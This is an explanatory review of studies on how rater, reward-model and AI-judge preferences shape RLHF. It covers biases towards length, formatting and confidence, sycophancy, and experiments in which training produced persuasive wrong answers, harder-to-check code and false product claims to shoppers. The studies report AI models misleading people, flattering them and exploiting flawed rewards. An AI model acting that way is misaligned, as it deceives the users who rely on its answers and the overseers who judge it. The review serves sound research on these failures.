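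The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. The results therefore don't show how far people were rewarding flattery and how far they were punishing criticism. Hired raters also usually judge answers to someone else's problem, though the preference did appear when people only imagined being in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. That is plausible, but they measured people's reactions and didn't train a model on them.

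### Whether knowledge, time and help reduce the bias

Raters trained by AI companies may be better at this than the participants in these experiments. Some are specialists, and they may have detailed guidelines, search tools and more time.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared two groups of judges. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, with or without planted errors, in about 100 or 50 words, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. One wrong answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The first group was 377 crowd workers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The second was 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who spent about two minutes on each comparison.

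Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and these ratings imply how often one kind of answer should beat another if a tie counts as half a win:

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct long answer beats long answer with several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct short answer beats long answer with several major errors | 42% | 69% |
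| Correct long answer beats long answer with one minor error | 52% | 54% |

The crowd slightly preferred a long answer with several major errors to a correct answer half as long. The graduates preferred the correct answer by a wide margin. Neither group distinguished much between a correct answer and one with a single small error, such as an invented name or a wrong number. The graduates judged only 200 pairs, so their percentages are rough. They also differed from the crowd in both schooling and time spent, and Wu and Aji had deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, so the graduates' better judgments may be due more to care than to expertise.

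Programming is a harder test, because a programmer can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked the free version of ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than the human answers. They then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with those from the site. The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct, concise and useful.

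The programmers still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though all of them tested at least some of the code. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that thorough, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and some liked the polite, textbook style. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. A study of 12 people could easily miss such a link. Steyvers and colleagues had more participants and also found no clear benefit from expertise, although they relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

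Checklists have had mixed results. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not significantly improve their judgments. A checklist can remind raters to consider accuracy, but they still need the time and knowledge to check facts.

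Feedback had a larger effect in an experiment on trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult two-choice questions with a chatbot instructed to argue either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the unreliable chatbot was at least as persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

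The chatbot in this experiment was told to argue for a falsehood, which makes its answers harder to judge than most that a rater sees, and participants were deciding what to believe rather than which answer to reward. But the same problem can arise in preference data, because a rater who picks a confident wrong answer and never learns that it was wrong has no reason to choose differently next time.

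## Audits of preference data and reward models

A rater's taste can affect a language model only if it gets into the training signal, which usually requires a reward model to learn it. Researchers look for such tastes in preference data and in reward models' scores.

The real answers in preference data differ in several features at once. A longer answer may also be more complete, so simply counting features in chosen and rejected answers can't show whether raters preferred the length or the completeness. Matched pairs isolate one feature by comparing two versions of the same answer, provided the rewriting changes only that feature.

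Win rates on matched pairs are easy to misread. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so even a tiny bonus for bold type makes the bold version win every pair. A win rate of 90% is evidence of a consistent bonus, but that bonus may be small, and its effect on training depends on its size.

### Small leanings in the data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic or assertive. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant. The features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

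No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against hedging in four preference datasets, which they searched for expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's") and doubt ("I think it's"). Expressions of doubt were rarer in chosen answers (4.47%) than in rejected ones (5.02%), and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%), although the researchers had suspected that raters favoured them. This pattern fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that sounding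 unsure hurts an answer more than sounding sure helps it. Some hedged answers were probably rejected for good reason, since a model may hedge more when its answer is less reliable.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets. It was longer in 56% of human judgements on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset; 60% of pairs from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decided the winner; and 63% of pairs from RLCD, where the preferences were generated automatically.

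Most of these preferences are about as strong as the one in the earlier worked example, where a phrase multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.24. With β at 0.1, that was enough to raise the share of answers containing the phrase from 10% to nearly half, if the reward model learned the preference at its true strength.

### From a leaning to a score

Reward models often don't match the strength of raters' preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score several answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, where raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. The training records suggest that this happened because length was one of the few things the model could easily learn. It could barely separate the two answers in most pairs, and where it did separate them confidently,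 it mostly favored the longer one, even when raters had chosen the shorter.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at a given length, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Better scores at a given length accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

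Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. With language models as judges in place of human raters, the resulting answers beat the starting model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The gap was just as small on the other two datasets.

RLHF did more than add words. The length-only model's WebGPT answers improved while averaging 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift steered the model away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers.

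One reward model also penalized hedging more strongly than human raters did. Zhou and colleagues tested the model, an open one from the OpenAssistant project, on questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the model favors plain wording over expressions of doubt by odds of about 360 to 1. The raters' preference was much weaker, but the answers they compared also differed in many other ways, while the test answers differed in little except the wording.

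A reward model can pick up a bias from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained one on a dataset from which they had removed every answer with bold type or lists. Given two versions of an answer, it scored the one with a list higher 51% of the time. When they added enough pairs in which the answer with a list always won to make up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold type raised the win rate for bold answers from 57.5% to 88%.

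The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because people wrote the corrections without explanations, while a related reward model had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

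Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. For example, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in 13 open checkpoints. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint.

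### Five faults added on purpose

Unlike the audits above, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and reward models disagree about the same texts. It examined five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Its example of a vague answer is close to what readers mean by prose without substance: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

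For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should be in both texts. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because its questions were about language-processing research.

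Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs. The table gives the results and the effect of a correction the researchers tried afterwards.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in reward models' rate after correction (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 | +4.7 |
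| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

When two answers differed mainly in length, jargon or vagueness, people usually preferred the one with less of it. This counts against the simple explanation that raters like padding and the reward model accurately learns that preference. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favor jargon, but they didn't match people's tendency to reject it either. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, so choosing at random would have done about as well.

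The human verdicts are noisy too, especially on length. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one in six length pairs, so some of the disagreement on length comes from the human judges.

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data for the source of the biases. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, and a reward model trained only on the choices could easily learn to reward the jargon.

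Their correction was to train the reward models further on pairs in which only the rejected answer had a given feature, such as jargon. To make these pairs, they took existing ones where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They used 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

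Most of that improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the long version less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. They favoured long answers less in general, without clearly getting better at identifying the ones people disliked. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did to begin with.

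### Newer reward models

The usual account of length bias no longer holds for some of the best open reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five of them, including the one at the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise and one wordy. The concise correct answers averaged about 170 words, the wrong answers about 180, and the wordy correct answers 477.

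The oldest model, the OpenAssistant one that Zhou and colleagues had tested, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it often picked the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer if the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think these efforts can overcorrect.

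The penalty for hedging has been more persistent. All five reward models tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedged version would serve a reader better, so the models favour unearned confidence here. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also found that sycophancy persists, and that scores depend on how closely an answer matches the style of particular language models.

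Removing one bias can leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested an open reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published attempts at such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

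Auditors can also miss a bias they never thought to test for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that needs no preset list of features. It compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers to propose explanations for the scores, then checks them by changing the text. But nearly all of this work is on open reward models. The Claude 2 test is a rare look at a commercial one, and Anthropic's own researchers ran it.

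### AI judges

AI judges now supply so many of the preferences that what they favor matters at least as much as what reward models favor. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues cite Wu and Aji's work as evidence that AI judges can favor style over substance, and add their own cases in which bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content.

They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare 200 pairs for each of several features. Apart from the feature in question, the two answers were identical. It favoured every feature:

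| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate for the version with it |
|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.75% |
| Links | 87.25% |
| Emojis | 86.75% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.75% |

People seem to share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, they tended to choose answers that were longer, had more bold type and lists, and sounded more affirmative. GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger in similar data. It also favored emojis and links, but the human voters did not.

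Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a better comparison, because their AI judges saw the same pairs of answers as people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also favoured long and vague answers much more than people did. A company that replaced its raters with one of these judges could therefore have increased flattery and padding, even though the human preferences it was trying to imitate were fairly sensible.

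AI judges seem to share some human biases, exaggerate them and add others. It is harder to establish whether they inherited the shared biases from preference training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model to finished assistant, and had every checkpoint judge 200 pairs of short stories by the other family. If training had given the judges a typicality bias, later checkpoints should have preferred predictable stories more strongly. When the checkpoints were asked which story was better, the estimated growth in that preference was always below one percentage point, although growth of about five points remained possible for the most unequal pairs.

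In most tests, training did make the judges favour longer stories more, and the order of the stories also affected their choices more when they were asked which was more creative. Asked that same question, the base models nearly always preferred a real story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained judges did so reliably, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked which story was better, every judge usually chose the real one, which shows how much a single word in the instructions can affect a judge's choices. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not carry over to the far more capable judges that companies use now.

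Instructions to rate each quality separately may reduce format bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the ratings were averaged. Separate ratings did little to improve the judgments of Wu and Aji's crowd workers, perhaps because crowd workers, unlike an AI judge, get tired and lose money by taking longer.

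### When longer answers deserve to win

Calling any of this a bias assumes that the feature adds nothing, which is often false for length and structure. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative, and Lambert points out that many users like fuller answers. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that gave longer answers after preference training and rose ten places on Arena. He also mentions that Meta's Llama 3 chat models did very well there while being more succinct than their rivals, so users don't always reward length.

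AlpacaEval and WildBench, two benchmarks that use AI judges, control for length by estimating how scores vary with it and adjusting them, so a model can no longer climb the rankings just by writing more. But the adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also lower the score of an answer that is longer because it contains more useful detail. The newer reward models that reject wordy correct answers show that a correction can go too far.

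Matched pairs address the objection more directly. In their length test, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and people chose the longer version only a third of the time. They might well have welcomed extra length that was informative. *BiasReducer* (2026) allows for this in its audit by counting an answer as too wordy only if it is substantially longer than the request warrants. But a language model makes that judgment, and it may have its own biases.

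The objection is much stronger for structure, because people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, which suggests that the reward models reflected a real preference. A list is easy to skim, which suits someone paid a dollar to compare two answers and explain the choice in a few minutes. It may suit many users too, but an argument can lose its connecting steps when a model breaks it into bullet points.

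## Accuracy and persuasiveness before and after training

Audits show what a reward model scores highly, but a language model trained on those scores won't necessarily learn to write that way. The direct test is to measure how often the same model's answers are right, and how often people believe them, before and after training. If people believe more of the answers but no more of them are right, training has made the model more persuasive but not more accurate.

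### More approval, no more accuracy

The best-known and most disputed experiment of this kind is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who distinguish three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, here a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human verdicts, and it is the only one that training raises directly. They expected the training reward to have the same weaknesses as human judgment, so that raising it would also raise human approval, even if correctness stayed the same. They call this "unintended" sophistry because researchers in earlier studies had prompted or trained models to mislead.

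Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers. For question-answering, they used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

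The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For question-answering, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on about 39,000 Arena comparisons and a task-specific one trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments for QuALITY answers. They had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed both of the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

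In the final evaluation, thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each group judged both models on 250 questions.

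| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, people judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time. They may also have become less willing to accept correct answers. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points. Since about half the answers were wrong, overall approval should have risen by about 12 points if acceptance of correct answers had stayed the same, but it rose by only 6. This estimate is rough because the acceptance rates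 cover only questions that both models got wrong.

The evaluators put effort into the task. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

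The evaluators' comments suggest that the question-answering model's arguments became more coherent after training. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained model defended the same option throughout. In one answer it invented statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

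Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which gave credit only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem. But the prose still wasn't good. The reward ignored the arguments models gave for their QuALITY answers. Those arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

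### The story the reward model never saw

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this experiment. When the researchers reran its code with the general reward model, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

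The code accounts for much of this. During reinforcement learning, it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In their fuller account on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues report using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories. It classified 86 to 89% of the shortened ones as missing information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

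Without the source text, the model usually couldn't determine which answer was right, but it had to pick one and had no option to indicate uncertainty. The reward model that scored it couldn't determine the right answer either. Under those conditions, training can improve almost nothing except the persuasiveness of the argument. Wen and colleagues had described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, but most engineers would treat a missing source text as a bug.

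Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment by giving the full story to both the language model and the general reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose too. In Wen and colleagues' version, accuracy had gone from about 52% before training to 50% after. The new result is evidence in favour of approval-based training, since training with a reward model based on general human preferences made the answers much more accurate once the reward model could read the source.

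The rerun by Chandna and colleagues doesn't completely overturn the original finding. It covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. They argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could fool people in the same way, which is reasonable but not certain. After the repair, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and those answers could have become more convincing even as their number fell. Checking this would require human evaluators.

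The cause of the improvement is also partly unclear. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions had removed that part of the original pattern. They didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

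The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun this experiment, and write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the training reward came from two easy tests, so the result is better evidence about weak tests than about taste in prose.

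Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong post that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate supervisors who can't check everything. They withheld the article from the reward model because, they argue, a person with limited time can't verify every claim against a long article. They add that many training frameworks shorten texts, and that they didn't ask for deception in their prompts, examples or rewards. They accept that people can disagree about what counts as "unintended".

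The reply is right that real raters often can't check an answer. But a hurried rater who has the passage can still look up a quotation, as the study's evaluators could, while a reward model without the passage can never detect a false one. In the earlier work cited as a precedent, judges who hadn't read the full story had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The experiment is decent evidence that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the judge can't check them, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. The large rises in false acceptance for question-answering shouldn't be quoted as estimates of that frequency.

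### A shop assistant trained to satisfy

In a second before-and-after comparison, the model again has information its judge can't see, but here the gap is part of the scenario. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. They tested assistants in a simulated marketplace where a customer wants a product with some feature, such as 5G or an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of product details, but the customer can see only the price.

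For each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers made three versions. The cheapest product had the desired feature, lacked it, or had a blank in the table. They then compared the claims that Llama 3 8B made before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
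| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table had no information, the model expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% of the time afterwards. The added confidence was unjustified, and it is consistent with the penalty for hedging that auditors have found in reward models. Evaluators were still happier with the trained assistant and gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating.

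Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model no longer had the correct information or had only stopped reporting it. They asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave each option as its belief. After RLHF, its claims to customers correlated much less with these probabilities, and the researchers conclude that the model still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it. An assistant that says yes to nearly everything will tend to score badly on this measure whatever the reason, so this result adds only a little to the table above.

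They also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance, which is close to what many readers complain about. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. The other two are weasel words ("studies suggest it may help") and unverified claims, which have no evidence behind them. All four became more common in the marketplace after RLHF. Empty rhetoric reportedly increased by 39.8%, paltering by 57.8%, weasel words by 26.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The increases were much smaller on 2,400 other scenarios covering 100 different assistant roles (about 8 to 10%) and on political questions (about 4 to 10%).

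Weasel words increased after training, while admissions of uncertainty fell sharply. Raters who dislike doubt might reward a vague qualifier like "may help in some cases" because it leaves a customer hopeful, and penalize a more useful one like "the listing doesn't give this information" because it doesn't. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The counts of these four habits are less reliable than the figures on false claims, which depend on facts that are far easier to check, such as whether a phone has 5G. An AI judge, o3-mini, labelled the text for the habits. People who labelled some of the same text barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of people 70 to 90% of the time, but that majority is a weak standard because the people mostly disagreed.

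Misleading statements harmed customers more than empty rhetoric did. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each habit worsened people's purchases, holding the other three constant. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect before or after RLHF. Paltering was harmful before training, and its estimated effect nearly doubled afterwards, from −0.49 to −0.89 on their scale of how well the purchase served the customer. So text can become emptier without making a simple purchase worse, though someone reading an essay may well care more about the emptiness.

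This is stronger evidence than the QuALITY result that training on approval can increase false claims, because the model had the relevant facts and could have reported them. But the models were small and were rewarded for how satisfied people were right after the conversation, before they could find out what they had bought. That reward is more like a user's thumbs-up than the judgment of a trained rater who can look things up. Chandna and colleagues, who make the same distinction, accept that optimising for user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that experiments like Wen and colleagues' show how much this happens with hired raters.

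### When training makes models more truthful

InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. Even if the example answers used in its training explain part of the improvement, this result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that training on human approval makes models less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback all reduced false statements, particularly conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

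These results may differ because some judges could check answers against the source and others could not. InstructGPT became more accurate on tasks whose prompts included the source, and so did the model in the repaired QuALITY experiment, where the reward model had the whole story. In the original QuALITY experiment, the reward model did not have the story, and the marketplace customers did not have the product table. In those cases, training made models more persuasive rather than more accurate, or led them to state outright falsehoods. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a confident wrong answer wins when too few raters spot its mistake.

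*More RLHF, More Trust?* fits this pattern less well. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, which cover general helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either DPO or reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured truthfulness with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception. For each question, the model picks the one correct answer from four or five options.

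Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. The paper calls the decline slight, so the 25% is probably a relative drop from a fairly low starting accuracy. Most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning, before any model had trained on comparisons.

Approval might still have contributed, because the fine-tuning examples were answers that raters had chosen. But training on the comparisons themselves, which is what people usually mean when they blame RLHF, did less of the damage. The models also became better at recognising morally wrong actions, failing to do so about 39% of the time, down from 57% before training. Li and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences is poorly matched to specific aims such as truthfulness, and that some of the training data may do little for those aims or even harm them.

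Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how a model writes. A model could pick the correct option but explain it badly, or pick the wrong one but admit that it was guessing.

Training models to sound warmer may also make them less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal tone, but required every factual detail to stay the same. The trained models were still less reliable and more inclined to agree with users. If this finding is right, raters could make a model less accurate without rewarding a single false statement, by rewarding a manner that tends to come with agreement. Raters may not reward warmth, though, since Cheng and colleagues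 found that a warm tone had no significant effect on how people rated advice.

### Losing track of the odds

A model's estimates of how likely it is to be right can also become less accurate after training. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its results, so that answers it gives a 70% chance are correct about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

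The charts show the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, not the tone of its prose, so they don't prove that raters taught it to sound sure of itself, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Training can also ruin calibration by concentrating probability on the best guess, even if the reward depends only on correctness. Suppose that a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%, and that these are the true odds. A reward model with the same information, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, would on average score A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The model would then choose A 92% of the time, though A is right only 60% of the time.

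This makes the model more accurate when it has to answer, since A is the better guess. But anyone who read 92% as the chance that A is correct would be badly misled. Whether the prose also becomes overconfident depends on whether training ever favors writing "I'm not sure".

### Why admit ignorance in an exam?

Kalai and colleagues think language models are usually not rewarded for admitting uncertainty, and they mostly blame tests rather than raters. Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking instructions may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains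 false details.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce some falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true, because some facts follow no pattern. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training doesn't teach the model to abstain because developers keep optimising for tests on which abstaining scores worse than guessing.

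They propose telling the model how mistakes will be scored. The instructions might ask for an answer only if the model is more than 90% confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −9 for an error. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p is greater than t.

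This explanation of confident guesses has several strengths. It doesn't depend on raters being gullible, and it fits the growth of training on verifiable rewards, where the same all-or-nothing marking can become the training signal. It also fits part of the QuALITY experiment, which made the model choose an answer when it usually hadn't seen the evidence. Kalai and colleagues make the point about accuracy in the title of the version they published in Nature in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

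The weakness of this argument is that a low score on a public test changes a model only if developers respond to it, by choosing another checkpoint, changing the data or rewarding answers that score better. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause false statements. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk that the work is "entirely theoretical". The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under this kind of marking, but not how much of any real model's guessing results from such marking.

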